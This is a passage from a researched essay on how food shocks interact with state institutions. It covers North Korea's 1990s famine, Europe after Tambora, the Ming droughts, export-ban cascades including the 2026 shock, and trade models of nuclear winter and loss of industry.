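North Korea has little good farmland, and by the 1980s it was using more than three times as much fertiliser per hectare as the United States. Its fertiliser plants and irrigation pumps depended on oil, which the Soviet Union sold cheaply. *Turning Back the Clock* (Noland, 2024) reports that Soviet oil deliveries to the country fell by more than 75 per cent in volume between 1990 and 1991. North Korea's government launched a campaign called "Let's eat two meals a day", whereas Vietnam, which had also lost Soviet support, turned to reform and exports.

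The North Korean government later blamed the famine on the floods of 1995, which submerged perhaps a quarter of the rice paddies. But the ration system, on which most city people depended, had effectively stopped working in the north-east a year earlier. Natsios (1999), in *The Politics of Famine in North Korea*, attributes only 15 to 20 per cent of the food deficit to floods and droughts. Noland thinks the final trigger was China's decision to cut grain exports to North Korea in 1993 and 1994 because food prices were rising in China.

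North Korea's government had defaulted on its foreign debts in 1975, so it could not borrow to buy grain. *Famine in North Korea* (Noland and Haggard, 2007) argues that it could still have avoided the famine by keeping up commercial imports or seeking international aid energetically. Its spending supports this argument. According to Byman and Lind's *Pyongyang's Survival Strategy*, Kim Jong Il spent a billion dollars in 1995 enlarging the palace that held the body of his father, whom he had succeeded the year before. At 200 dollars a tonne, that sum would buy 5 million tonnes of maize, more than 200 kilograms for every North Korean. But much of it probably went on local labour and materials, and that part could not have paid for grain abroad.

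Hunger then damaged the system for collecting food. In 1995 the state cut the yearly grain ration for farm families from 167 kilograms a person to 107, which provides about 1,050 calories a day. Farmers responded by harvesting early and hiding grain. In 1996 half the maize crop went missing, nearly 1.3 million tonnes, enough to provide the old ration for almost eight million people. The army sent soldiers to guard the fields, but they were hungry too, and farmers bribed them to join in.

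People still ate the hidden maize, so the country lost less food than the ration system did. But farmers also spent more of their time on private gardens and illegal plots on steep mountainsides, which probably reduced the total harvest. The damage then fell on the cities, where about 70 per cent of the population lived. A kilogram of maize in the farmers' markets cost as much as an industrial worker earned in a month.

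North Korea's government chose whom to feed during the famine of the 1990s. It stopped sending food to four eastern provinces in 1994, and from 1996 it seems to have reserved rations for Pyongyang, workers in critical industries and party officials. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Famine in North Korea*, some of those provinces were later denied foreign aid as well. In January 1998 the government announced that each family was responsible for feeding itself.

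Many North Korean families came to rely on markets for food during the famine of the 1990s. Natsios cites a survey of 440 refugees, in which 39 per cent of people in the far north-east relied mainly on markets for food and under 6 per cent on rations. Refugees are not representative of the population, but the Asia Society's *How North Korea Starved* similarly reports that the typical household nationwide was getting most of its food from markets by about the end of the decade. Noland describes these markets as a product of state failure that the government later tried to control.

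Estimates of deaths in the North Korean famine range from 240,000 to 3.5 million (Natsios, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025, *Is There a Famine in North Korea?*). The main estimates use different methods. Goodkind and West (2001), in *The North Korean Famine and Its Demographic Impact*, combined a survey of child nutrition with the pattern of deaths in China's Great Famine. Kim, in *The Demographic Impacts of Prolonged Famine in North Korea*, and Spoorenberg and Schwekendiek (2012), in *Demographic Changes in North Korea (1993-2008)*, later used the North Korean censuses of 1993 and 2008.

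| Study | Extra deaths | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Natsios | 2–3 million | Refugees and defectors |
| Goodkind and West | 600,000–1 million | Child nutrition survey, Chinese death pattern |
| Kim | 482,000 | Two censuses |
| Spoorenberg and Schwekendiek | 240,000–420,000 | Two censuses |

The highest estimates of the death toll look too high. Some relied on refugees, many of whom came from the hungriest provinces. Another, of 3 million, relied on the number of seats in the national assembly, although the rule linking seats to population had changed in 1992. The census figures are also a problem because the government produced them. The 1993 tables by age omit some 691,000 people, apparently including soldiers and prisoners, and that is more than Kim's estimate of the deaths. Kim adjusted for the gap, but the result is sensitive to the adjustment. The toll seems most likely to have been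 between 250,000 and 1 million, or roughly 1 to 5 per cent of the population.

In 1997 the commander of American forces in South Korea said North Korea would "disintegrate", and a panel of government and outside experts expected the regime to last five years at most. Hendrix contrasted the absence of protest in Pyongyang with unrest in India, but this is weak evidence of calm because the state fed Pyongyang. In Hamhung, the city the famine hit hardest, the secret police uncovered a planned coup by army officers in 1995. A defector told Natsios that Kim Jong Il had tried to close the farmers' markets but had to withdraw the order because of unrest in the cities. This claim rests on one defector's account, but it is consistent with the markets' survival.

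Byman and Lind attribute the regime's survival mainly to control. The regime allowed no independent organisations around which protest could form. An official watched over each group of 30 to 50 families, and the police could punish a suspect's parents, children and cousins as well. The rulers also looked after the officers and officials who might otherwise have removed them.

By the definitions used for Somalia and Sri Lanka, North Korea's state did not collapse and its government did not fall. The police, the army and the party kept working. But the ministry that was supposed to feed people stopped doing so across much of the country, factory wages became almost worthless, and as many as 300,000 people crossed into China, although many soon returned. The state survived and broke down at the same time, so a dataset that recorded only whether the rulers changed would miss the breakdown. The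 markets probably kept the loop between hunger and breakdown from getting stronger, because food could now reach people without the ministry, but they did little for anyone with nothing to sell.

### Europe after Tambora, 1816 to 1817

Tambora, a volcano in present-day Indonesia, erupted in April 1815, and much of western and central Europe had an unusually cold summer in 1816. The historian John Post called what followed "the last great subsistence crisis in the Western world". The harvest failed in Ireland, Wales, parts of Britain, Switzerland and south-west Germany. The harvest was almost normal in Scandinavia and the northern Baltic (Luterbacher and Pfister, 2015), and western Russia had grain to spare.

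The south-west German states of Baden and Württemberg had already suffered poor harvests and years of French exploitation during Napoleon's wars. According to the Deutsches Historisches Museum's *The Year without a Summer* (2016), grain prices soared, farmers slaughtered their cattle, and people looted food and baked bread from straw and bark. The supply system broke down. In Württemberg, deaths exceeded births in 1816–17, and many people emigrated, mostly to Russia. Quartz reports that death rates across the continent rose by 50 per cent between 1815 and 1817, which is hard to believe for an average that includes regions where the harvest barely failed.

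Hunger led to revolts in Germany and France, according to the University of Bern. England's riots are harder to blame on the volcano. In East Anglia, wheat prices rose by about a third between March and May 1816, and labourers were rioting by April, months before that year's crop was due. A cold spring may have pushed up prices, but the end of the Napoleonic wars had also left many people without work. *Simulating crop yield losses in Switzerland* (Flückiger, Brönnimann and colleagues, 2017) likewise describes the crisis as a bad harvest that coincided with a bad economy.

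The governments were poorly placed to help, because several German rulers had new subjects, acquired in Napoleon's time, and the church organisations that had once relieved the poor no longer existed. MoneyMuseum's *Climate change* describes how they improvised. The Queen of Württemberg urged rich people to set up welfare committees, which served the hungry a cheap soup of barley and lentils. Many governments subsidised the grain trade and abolished internal customs barriers. The queen's brother, Emperor Alexander I of Russia, sent grain and money to western Europe.

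It is hard to say how many lives the committees saved, because nobody seems to have compared similar districts with and without them, and the harvest of 1817 also brought relief. Emigration must have helped those who stayed by leaving fewer people to feed. The crisis also led Württemberg's king to found an agricultural school at Hohenheim and a farm fair at Cannstatt in 1818, both intended to improve farming.

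No major European government fell over the crisis. Post argued that the upheaval encouraged an authoritarian turn in European politics, so fear of repression may have helped keep order where food relief did not. But the rulers of 1816 already feared revolution, and the best-known German crackdown, the Carlsbad Decrees of 1819, followed a political murder. They also had two advantages that the last Ming emperor lacked, since the Napoleonic Wars had just ended and a neighbour had surplus grain.

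### Two Ming droughts a century apart

The Ming dynasty survived a severe drought in northern China in 1585–1588, about sixty years before it fell. Tian and colleagues compared this drought with an earlier one in 1483–1486. There were few major wars during either drought, so relief did not have to compete with armies for grain. The researchers used local chronicles and official histories to grade drought and famine in each county, and noted where the government had sent relief or cancelled taxes.

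| | 1483–86 | 1585–88 |
|---|---|---|
| Counties with drought | 187 | 225 |
| No recorded famine | 48% | 53% |
| Famine, no recorded relief or tax exemption | 45% | 33% |
| Famine, with relief or tax exemption | 7% | 14% |
| Famine grade ÷ drought grade, without help | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Famine grade ÷ drought grade, with help | 0.67 | 0.49 |

The later drought was more severe but caused less famine relative to its severity. Tian and colleagues give two main reasons. Farmers had cleared much new land, and the cultivated area of Henan province nearly doubled between 1491 and 1578. The state's finances had also improved after reforms by the chief minister, Zhang Juzheng, so it could afford to help more counties. Compared with the 1480s, 2.5 times as many counties received tax exemptions and 2.8 times as many received relief.

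The figures are better evidence that famine became milder than that relief was the reason. Even in the 1580s, only 14 per cent of drought-hit counties got recorded help. Within each drought, counties with help did only slightly better than counties without it, while counties without help improved greatly from one drought to the next. More farmland, or something else that changed over the century, probably explains most of the improvement.

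This comparison may also understate the effect of relief. Officials would have sent grain to the places in most trouble, and the counties that received help did have slightly worse drought. The grading scheme also counts a record of relief as a sign of mild famine, so a county where relief prevented famine entirely would still be classed as a famine county. On the other hand, Tian and colleagues assume that a county with no record of famine had none, and a gap of five percentage points in the share of famine-free counties could easily be chance.

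Prices are a useful check because they do not depend on the grading. In 1486 chroniclers in Shaanxi recorded rice at 10,000 coins for a *dou*, a measure of volume. In 1587 recorded prices were about 1,000 coins in Shaanxi and around 150 in much of neighbouring Shanxi. Even so, chroniclers reported cannibalism in 32 counties during the later drought.

Politics also influenced where relief went. In the 1580s the region around Beijing received 35 per cent of the relief effort, while Henan, which had a worse drought, received 4 per cent. Shanxi received nearly half and still had the worst famine, with little farmland per person and badly eroded soil. Like North Korea's rulers, the Ming looked after their capital, but they also sent a good deal of grain elsewhere.

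### Railways, wages and reserves

British India offers better evidence on what keeps a failed harvest from becoming a famine, because railways reached its districts at different times. In *Can Openness Mitigate the Effects of Weather Shocks?* (2010), the economists Robin Burgess and Dave Donaldson compared districts before and after the railway arrived. They found that poor rain was much less likely to lead to famine once a district had a railway. In later work covering 1861 to 1930, they found that railways also made local prices and death rates respond less to poor rain.

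Suppose grain costs 10 rupees in the next province and freight costs 2. With a railway, traders will bring in grain whenever the local price rises much above 12. Without one, the price might reach 30. The railway helps a labourer who still has a wage, but one whose work disappeared with the harvest can't buy grain at either price. A railway can also carry grain away from people who have no money, as traders did from Wollo in 1973.

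After a disastrous famine in 1876–78, India's provincial governments wrote *famine codes* that told officials which warning signs to watch for and how to respond. Officials were to open public works that paid a subsistence wage and give free relief to people who could not work. The codes and the railways spread in the same decades, which makes their effects hard to separate. Since each code covered a whole province, comparisons between districts mostly reflect the railways. But the government built some lines because a district was prone to famine, so the districts with railways were not a random selection.

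Neither railways nor famine codes were enough when the harvest failed widely or officials did not act. Millions of Indians died in the famines of 1896–97 and 1899–1900, when the codes and much of the railway network already existed. In 1943 Bengal had both, but its government never declared a famine under the code.

Food reserves can make up a shortage when neighbouring regions refuse to sell food, as Bengal's neighbours did. About 88 per cent of the relief grain in the Ming drought of the 1580s came from two state granaries in Shandong, Linqing and Dezhou. These granaries worked because the state could still fill them in good years, guard them and move the grain. Reserves therefore help a state that is short of food much more than one that has already lost control of its roads.

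Aid agencies can sometimes deliver money where they cannot deliver grain. During Somalia's famine of 2011–12, armed groups kept the World Food Programme out of much of the south, so other agencies sent cash and vouchers to more than a million people, largely through private money-transfer firms. Traders brought in the food. Cash restores a person's entitlement in Sen's sense, but only if sellers have food and can deliver it. In a sealed town such as El Fasher before its fall, more money would mostly have raised prices.

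### Does food aid prolong wars?

Aid can also feed an army. *US Food Aid and Civil Conflict* (2014), by Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian, makes the best-known case for this, covering 125 poorer countries between 1971 and 2006. Countries at war tend to get more aid, so Nunn and Qian used the American wheat harvest as an instrumental variable. The US government bought surplus wheat to support farmers' incomes, and after a large harvest it had more to give away, mostly to countries that received American aid nearly every year. They therefore checked whether conflict rose more after a large harvest in these regular recipients than in occasional ones.

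They found that more American food aid made civil conflict more common and made existing conflicts last longer, but had no robust effect on whether new ones began. Theft of the kind seen in Somalia in 1992 is the obvious explanation, since fighters can eat or sell what they seize.

Paul Christian and Christopher Barrett challenged the method in *Spurious Regressions and Panel IV Estimation* (2024). The American wheat harvest rose for years and then fell back, and so did the number of civil conflicts in regular recipients. Two series that slowly rise and fall together will correlate even if they are unrelated. For example, wheat output might go from 50 to 80 and back to 60 over three decades, while the Cold War moves conflict in regular recipients from 15 per cent to 25 and back to 18. If conflict in occasional recipients stayed flat, the method would attribute the whole rise and fall in conflict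 to wheat.

Christian and Barrett tested Nunn and Qian's method by randomly reshuffling the aid among countries, so that it could not have caused the conflicts in the data. The method still tended to estimate that aid increased conflict, even in simulations built so that aid reduced it. This is a convincing reason to set Nunn and Qian's estimate aside. Aid may still do harm, and the theft in Somalia was real, but no good estimate now supports the claim that food aid prolongs wars on average.

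North Korea suggests why an average effect of food aid might not mean much. International agencies were meeting about 40 per cent of the country's food needs by 2000, according to the Association for Asian Studies' *North Korea's 1990s Famine in Historical Perspective*. Much of the aid went through the ration system, which strengthened the state, and the army took some of it. But Noland notes that officials needed somewhere to sell stolen food to profit from it, which gave them a reason to tolerate the markets. Natsios estimates that aid lowered market prices by 25 to 35 per cent. So stolen aid probably still helped hungry people, though less than aid that reached them directly, as American relief did in Russia in the 1920s.

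### Survival by repression, survival by relief

A study that counted surviving governments would score repression and relief as equally successful if the state survived under both, even if they left people with different amounts of food. The equation for the loop, F = s / (1 − ab), can be used to compare them. If a shock takes 20 per cent of the food and the loop strength, *ab*, is 0.5, the loss grows to 40 per cent. If repression stopped hunger from damaging the state at all, *a* would be zero and the loss would be 20 per cent. If relief instead replaced 15 of the 20 points and the loop stayed as strong as before, the loss would be 10 per cent.

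In practice repression rarely protects every institution, as North Korea's ration system showed, and it can raise *b* by closing off the ways people feed themselves. North Korea's government has been closing these off again since 2020, when it shut the border against Covid-19. Noland reports that nearly all the grain from cooperative farms is now supposed to go to the state, which has reopened its own grain shops to compete with the markets.

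Natsios and colleagues conclude that these restrictions led to mass deaths from starvation beginning in 2021, and that most of the country outside Pyongyang was probably in IPC phase 4. They relied heavily on press and refugee reports, which cannot establish a death rate. Noland judged in May 2024 that conditions did not appear severe, and harvests had improved by then. He worries more about the next crisis, when aid agencies may again have to work through a state that decides who eats. North Koreans may not be able to walk into China or trade across the border as some did in the 1990s, because both countries now guard it much more tightly.

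## How does a food shock in one region spread to governments elsewhere?

A bad harvest can hurt a government elsewhere even if its own harvest is good, either because imports cost more or because an exporter stops selling. In the 1990s, China cut grain exports to North Korea in response to rising prices. This was an ordinary response, since most governments under that kind of pressure put their own cities first.

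Countries trade about a quarter of the food the world grows. Andrea Zimmermann, an economist who worked on FAO's *The State of Agricultural Commodity Markets 2026* (2026), says countries use about 60 per cent of all possible trade links for food, up from 47 per cent in 2000. But trade in the main grains (wheat, maize and rice) is much more concentrated and depends on a handful of exporters, so a drought in one big exporter can affect the whole network.

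### Why one export ban leads to another

Only a small share of the world's staple crops is traded internationally. *Global Rice Output to Fall 9M Tonnes in 2026-27* (2026) cites projections that the world will grow 536.4 million tonnes of rice and import 59.7 million, or about 11 per cent of the crop. If exporters withhold 1 per cent of the world's rice, importing countries lose about 9 per cent of the rice they buy abroad.

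When a harvest falls, people have to eat less grain or feed less of it to animals, and higher prices push them to do so. Let *s* be the shortfall in per cent, *e* the percentage by which people cut their use when the price rises by 1 per cent, and *k* the share of world consumption that governments shield from the world price. If we ignore stocks and extra planting, then roughly

price rise = s / (e × (1 − k))

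Suppose food supply falls by 2 per cent, and consumption falls by 0.2 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in price. If no government shields its people, the price rises by 10 per cent. If governments shield half of all consumption, the other half has to make the whole cut, and the price rises by 20 per cent. If they shield 80 per cent, it rises by 50 per cent. Exporters shield their people by banning or taxing exports, and importers do it by cutting tariffs or paying subsidies. Each government that does so raises the price for everyone else, which gives other governments a stronger reason to do the same.

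An invented example shows why governments find it hard to resist banning exports. One country exports wheat and imports rice, and another exports rice and imports wheat. A family in either country eats a sack of each grain a month, at $20 a sack in a normal year. Bad harvests elsewhere raise both prices to $30. An export ban lowers the price of the banned grain to $20 at home and raises it to $45 everywhere else.

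| Monthly food bill | Wheat exporter | Rice exporter | Country that imports both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | $40 | $40 | $40 |
| Bad year, no bans | $60 | $60 | $60 |
| Wheat ban only | $50 | $75 | $75 |
| Rice ban only | $75 | $50 | $75 |
| Both bans | $65 | $65 | $90 |

A wheat ban saves families in the wheat-exporting country $10 a month whether or not the rice exporter also imposes a ban. The rice exporter faces the same choice, so both impose bans, and their families pay $65 instead of the $60 they would pay if neither did. A mutual promise to keep exporting would help both, but each would gain by breaking it. Families in the third country pay the most, and their government has no exports it could threaten to withhold.

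The example leaves out the exporters' farmers, who lose the chance to sell at $30. Farmers with political influence can stop a ban, which may be one reason not every exporter imposes one. Two governments that trade every year can also punish each other next season, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. That threat is weaker for leaders who doubt they will still be in office by then.

### The crises of 2007–08 and 2022

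Zimmermann's colleague George Rapsomanikis lists several pressures that pushed food prices up before 2008: slow growth in farm productivity, rising demand for animal feed in China and India, biofuel policies that diverted crops, and low stocks. Bad weather in Australia and the United States then set off the spike. Wheat prices doubled and rice prices tripled, and by one estimate the crisis pushed 100 million people into extreme poverty.

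Rice is the clearest case of a cascade, because its price rose even though the world's harvest had not failed. India restricted its rice exports in the autumn of 2007, Vietnam followed within months, and worried importers rushed to buy. The economists Will Martin and Kym Anderson later estimated that governments' attempts to shield their own markets caused 45 per cent of the rise in the world price of rice and almost 30 per cent of the rise in the price of wheat.

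Martin and Anderson attribute 45 per cent of the rise in the rice price to export restrictions and to importers lowering their tariffs, but the FAO economists attribute that share to export restrictions alone. The difference affects who is to blame, since a tariff cut in a poor importing country also raises the price for its neighbours. The estimates come from a simple model of supply and demand, so the exact shares are uncertain. Even if the true share were half as large, these policies would have added about 45 points to a price that started at 100. Haiti, whose prime minister lost office in April 2008, was among the countries buying rice.

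Governments restricted food exports again after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. According to the World Bank's *Why open markets matter for global food system resilience*, these measures covered 11 per cent of pre-pandemic food trade, up from 3 per cent before the pandemic. FAO's *State of Agricultural Commodity Markets explores how best to cope with shocks* reports that restrictions covered 16 per cent of traded calories in 2007–08 and 8 per cent during the pandemic. The two organisations measure different things, so the fall from 16 to 11 per cent may not be exact, but Rapsomanikis also describes the later restrictions as fewer and shorter.

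He gives part of the credit to the Agricultural Market Information System, which the G20 set up in 2011 to share figures on crops and stocks and bring policymakers together. Better information could plausibly calm a panic like the one over rice, though the FAO has a stake in the system's reputation. Luck helped too. The 2022 wheat harvest was very good, Ukraine sent some of its grain out by river, and the UN and Turkey brokered a deal that reopened its Black Sea ports for a time. Nobody has separated the effects of these factors from that of governments' restraint.

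Restraint did not keep prices low either, and fertiliser and energy costs rose at the same time as grain prices. The World Bank reports that across 51 countries the poorest households lost 23 per cent more real income than the richest. Some governments held local prices down with subsidies they could not afford, and prices jumped when they withdrew the subsidies.

### The world food shock of 2026

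The US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. *How Fertilizer Policies Could Exacerbate Hormuz Price Shocks* (Arita, Wang and Glauber, 2026) calculates that the closure put about a third of the world's seaborne fertiliser trade at risk, including some 21 million tonnes a year of export capacity for urea, the most widely used nitrogen fertiliser. Urea soon cost more than at any time since 2022, according to the World Bank's *Fertilizer prices surge as Strait of Hormuz disruptions tighten supplies*.

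Drought came next with El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that tends to dry out South and South-East Asia, and India had its weakest monsoon in more than a decade. Meanwhile, attacks on grain facilities around the Black Sea forced Egypt and Indonesia, two of the largest wheat importers, to look for other suppliers. Ships avoiding the Red Sea took the longer route around Africa, and freight rates rose by about 50 per cent on some routes. *Global food inflation is expected to intensify as supply shocks pile up* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne in mid-October, reports these events. It also reports that wheat prices had risen more than 30 per cent for the year and rice prices in the main Asian exporting countries 10 to 13 per cent.

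In December the FAO put the 2026 cereal harvest at 3,000 million tonnes, 1.7 per cent below the previous year's but slightly more than it expected the world to use. The FAO food price index fell during the autumn, and in November it was 17.6 per cent below its 2022 peak, according to *World food prices extend monthly fall in November* (2026). Rice prices, however, rose 4.8 per cent that month as some Asian importers returned to the market.

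Rice stocks are also unevenly spread. Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Rice Buffer Could Help Shield Cambodia from El Niño Exposure* (2026) reports that China has 8.6 months of rice in stock, Thailand 3.6 and Cambodia 3.1. Apart from Japan, the other economies in the region have two months or less. A large world total does little to help Indonesia if most of the rice stays in Chinese warehouses.

The restrictions that clearly followed the 2026 shock were on fertiliser. China limited its exports and Egypt tightened its own rules, according to *The Hidden Cost of Fertilizer Export Restrictions in Times of Crisis*, published by IICA, an agricultural institute for the Americas. Brazil, India, Ethiopia and Vietnam are among the importers most exposed to the Chinese limits. India and Pakistan also subsidise fertiliser, so their farmers have less reason to cut back when the world price rises. This is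 the *k* of the price formula, applied to fertiliser. IFPRI, a food policy research institute, warned that such policies might determine whether urea peaked at $700 or $900 a tonne.

IFPRI's *How are fertilizer markets coping* (2026) reports that by September the nitrogen fertilizers urea and ammonia had fallen back close to pre-war prices, while phosphate remained expensive because the sulphur needed to make it was scarce. Earlier in the crisis, Arita and Glauber had argued in *Will the Iran crisis lead to another round of food price spikes?* that the usual conditions for a spike were absent. They were right that stocks would cushion the initial shock. The later rise in wheat prices came largely from the Black Sea and could not have been predicted from the closure of Hormuz.

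Food exporters had mostly not followed with bans of their own, as far as Reuters' reporting shows. Reuters warned in October that large suppliers might ban exports and that high prices raised the risk of unrest, but its story named no government that had imposed a ban or faced unrest. One story can't show how many protests took place, but the wave of riots that a simple price threshold would imply had not become an obvious feature of the crisis by then.

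Muhamad Yasin, a 63-year-old parking attendant in Jakarta with four children, told Reuters that the price of a meal of rice, tempeh and tofu had risen from 7,000 or 8,000 rupiah to 15,000, and that he was skipping meals. In Egypt, the price of a large loaf of unsubsidised bread rose from four pounds in July to about five. Subsidised bread protects poorer Egyptians from that increase but shifts the cost to the state's budget.

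Governments can also run short of foreign currency. Food Security Portal's *Iran Crisis* explains that when import prices rise more than export prices, a country has fewer dollars to spend and prices at home go up. Ghana and Nigeria export crude oil but import refined fuel and most of their fertiliser, so even they may suffer before the extra oil money arrives. A government in this position risks a crisis like Sri Lanka's in 2022.

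Much of the effect may come in 2027. Importers in the Middle East and Africa delayed purchases after good harvests at home, and an economist at the International Grains Council expects them to start buying again at the same time. Farmers are also deciding what to plant while fertiliser and fuel are expensive. The FAO thinks South Africa's maize area could shrink by about 10 per cent.

### What happens to the grain trade in models of a catastrophe

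In 2015, Michael Puma and colleagues built a network of countries linked by food trade and removed exporters from it. The system stayed stable only while the main hubs kept selling. If the United States stopped, many countries would lose food that they had no direct way of buying elsewhere. The researchers also found three usual reasons why governments impose export bans: a bad harvest at home, a bad harvest in a country they buy from, and a ban by a neighbour. A worldwide crop failure would give nearly every government all three reasons.

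*Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) presents the most relevant model for a global catastrophe. It takes 2022 trade in wheat, maize, rice and soya beans and reduces each country's exports by the same percentage as its yields, under two scenarios. The first is a worldwide loss of electricity and industry, such as a severe solar storm might cause, in a year when stocks of fuel, fertiliser and pesticide have run out. The second is abrupt sunlight reduction, in which soot, ash or dust high in the atmosphere causes years of dimmed sunlight and cold.

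| Catastrophe | Effect on food imports |
|---|---|
| Loss of electricity and industry | Most countries lose 25–50% |
| 5 million tonnes of soot | Some countries lose half their maize |
| 16 million tonnes of soot | Many countries lose from 40% to nearly all |
| 37 million tonnes of soot | Most countries lose 50–100% |
| 150 million tonnes of soot | Imports almost stop for most countries |

The 37-million-tonne case represents a war between India and Pakistan with 250 nuclear weapons. It does more damage to trade than the loss of industry, even though median wheat yields fall by a similar amount, because the cold hits the high-latitude countries that export the most. Norway and Mongolia lose nearly all their wheat imports. China, Turkey, Indonesia and Egypt lose the most by weight, and Turkey alone would be short of about 8 million tonnes. Nearly every country in the Northern Hemisphere loses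 most or all of its imported maize.

Rice does better, with most countries losing 30 to 50 per cent, because India is the leading exporter and stays fairly warm. Australia would be the only big wheat exporter left, so the world wheat trade would practically end if its government stopped exports. Removing the warring countries altogether makes little further difference to imports. In a separate test, Jehn and colleagues removed the largest exporters one by one, and the wheat network fell apart once 10 to 20 per cent of them were removed.

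Simulations of nuclear war suggest a possible tipping point between 37 and 47 million tonnes of soot, at which countries begin to trade mostly within their own blocs. The evidence is thin because it depends on a change in network statistics between two simulated wars.

In the model by Jehn and colleagues, no government bans exports and no importer finds a new supplier. They therefore describe their results as the least change to expect from yield losses alone, unless people scale up other foods. The results may understate the damage considerably. Suppose a country harvests 100 tonnes, eats 60 and exports 40, and then loses 30 per cent of its crop. If it still eats 60 tonnes, it has only 10 left to export, a fall of 75 per cent.

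| Tonnes | Normal year | Exports fall in line with yields | Home consumption comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Eaten at home | 60 | 42 | 60 |
| Exported | 40 | 28 | 10 |

In the model, the exporter's own people would accept 30 per cent less food so that exports could continue. A government that fed its people first would instead cut exports by 75 per cent, and would stop them altogether once the harvest had fallen by 40 per cent. An exporter that feeds much of its grain to animals could slaughter some of the animals and keep exporting, but its farmers and voters would have to agree.

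The model probably also underestimates the effects of losing industry because it lets ships and lorries run as usual while assuming that fuel production has stopped. Adaptation could reduce the effects, since traders do find new routes and partners, as they did for Ukrainian grain in 2022, and farmers could switch to hardier winter wheat. These changes seem unlikely to outweigh a wave of export bans after a large soot cloud, but no model has included both.

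### When trade stops protecting

In ordinary years the case for trade is strong because local crop failures tend to cancel out. The world's worst crop loss since 1961 was about 5.5 per cent, while the average country's worst loss was 29 per cent. After two hurricanes destroyed part of Honduras's maize in late 2020, imports rose sharply and steadied the market. Zimmermann's team found that a weather shock cut wheat trade by about 1.6 per cent within two or three months. Trade had recovered after five or six months, but prices take longer to come back down.

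The case against trade is that it spreads a shock to countries with no shortage of their own and lets countries come to rely on food that a foreign government can withhold. The arguments for and against trade can both be right, at different sizes of shock. Depending on imports leaves a country worse off if those imports fall by a larger share than its own harvest would have. In a nuclear winter, that would happen first in warm countries that buy much of their grain from the north, because their own fields might still produce fairly well while foreign supplies vanished.

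The exporter in the last example can be used to estimate, very roughly, how far the world harvest would have to fall to cut imports by about 29 per cent, as much as the average country lost in its own worst year. If exporters feed their own people first, each 1 per cent lost from the harvest takes 2.5 per cent from exports, so a world harvest about 12 per cent below normal would be enough, with the loss spread evenly. If exporters shared the loss equally with their customers, the world harvest would have to fall by 29 per cent.

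Panic could lower the turning point, as rice in 2008 suggests, and large stocks could raise it, as they seem to have done so far in 2026. The 12 per cent figure also assumes a hypothetical exporter that sells 40 per cent of its crop. But 12 per cent is more than twice the worst world loss in the modern record, so all the evidence that trade protects countries comes from smaller shocks.

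## What would happen to institutions in a global food catastrophe?

A world harvest only about 12 per cent below normal could seriously harm importing countries if exporters feed their own people first. Global catastrophe researchers have modelled crop losses more than seven times as large. Their models cover climate, crops and trade in some detail but mostly leave out ministries, police forces, banks and markets, although the number of deaths may depend largely on whether those keep working.

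*It's time to consider global catastrophic food failures* (Wescombe, Garcia Martínez and colleagues, 2025) defines a *global catastrophic food failure* as a food shortage that overwhelms the ability of governments and companies to respond, so that only extraordinary measures could help. It starts quickly, lasts for years and cuts the world's food supply by 5 to 10 per cent or more. The 1988 crop loss, just over 5.5 per cent, was near the bottom of that range but lasted only one season. Because the definition includes the ability to respond, a crop loss that is catastrophic for badly prepared governments could mean only a few bad years for others.

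Wescombe and colleagues cite forecasts that a climate-changing eruption, a nuclear war and a collapse of the Atlantic Ocean's main circulation each have a more than 10 per cent chance of happening over the century. If each chance were exactly 10 per cent and the events were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. That isn't the chance of a food catastrophe, since a nuclear war could be too small to cause one.

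### Where each catastrophe would enter the loop

A great eruption would damage harvests first and leave ports, factories and ministries intact in most countries, while a nuclear war would damage all of these at once. Rivers, Hinge and colleagues (2024), in *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine*, studied a war between Russia and the United States in which 4,400 warheads set cities on fire, sending 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. By the end of the second year the world's croplands would be 16°C colder on average, with 85 per cent less sunlight and 68 per cent less rain or snow. Soot from burning cities rises higher than volcanic haze, so the cold could last 10 to 15 years.

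Rivers and colleagues took their crop-loss estimates from an earlier study led by Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University. Xia's team estimated that 150 million tonnes of soot would cut world crop production by 89 per cent. For wars between India and Pakistan, it estimated losses from 7 per cent with 5 million tonnes of soot to as much as 50 per cent with 47 million.

The amount of soot a war would produce is much less certain. Estimates of how well modern cities would burn differ so widely that some researchers consider nuclear winter impossible and others consider it all but guaranteed. Brian Toon, a scientist on Xia's team, lectured on these uncertainties at Stanford in October. According to the lecture announcement, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), explosions could kill hundreds of millions of people, while environmental change and the breakdown of society together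 could kill ten times as many. That estimate combines the two causes, so it doesn't show how many deaths breakdown would add.

A loss of electricity would first disrupt industry and the organisations that depend on it, and then food production. Solar storms, cyberattacks, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere or a pandemic that kept workers at home could cause such a loss. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, by Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, estimates that yields of wheat, maize, rice and soya beans would fall by 15 to 37 per cent in the first year, depending on the crop, if governments rationed the remaining fuel, fertiliser and pesticide. Once those ran out, yields would fall by 35 to 48 per cent. Parts of Europe, the Americas, India, China and Indonesia could lose up to 75 per cent, while most African countries would lose less because they use fewer industrial inputs.

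Moersdorf and colleagues got these figures by dividing farmland into squares about 9 kilometres across, estimating how yields vary with fertiliser, pesticide, irrigation and machinery after allowing for climate and soil, and then predicting yields without the industrial inputs. Farms that use a lot of fertiliser may differ from other farms in ways the data don't capture. The model also leaves out improved seed varieties for lack of data, which probably makes the estimated losses too small.

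The mildest scenario is a *multiple breadbasket failure*, in which extreme weather ruins harvests in several major grain regions in the same year and cuts yields by more than 10 per cent. It would damage no infrastructure, and the weather might be normal again a year later. But the loss would be about twice the worst global loss since 1961, and governments would probably respond with export bans.

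### Mass famine or enough food for everyone

For the 150-million-tonne case, Xia's team estimated that more than 5 billion people would have no food by the end of the second year. Rivers and colleagues started from the same crop losses, but their most hopeful scenario has enough food for everyone, with 9 per cent to spare.

| Assumption | Xia's team | Rivers and colleagues' most hopeful case |
|---|---|---|
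| Food trade between countries | Stops | Continues |
| Stored food | Gone after the first year | Rationed to last through the coldest years |
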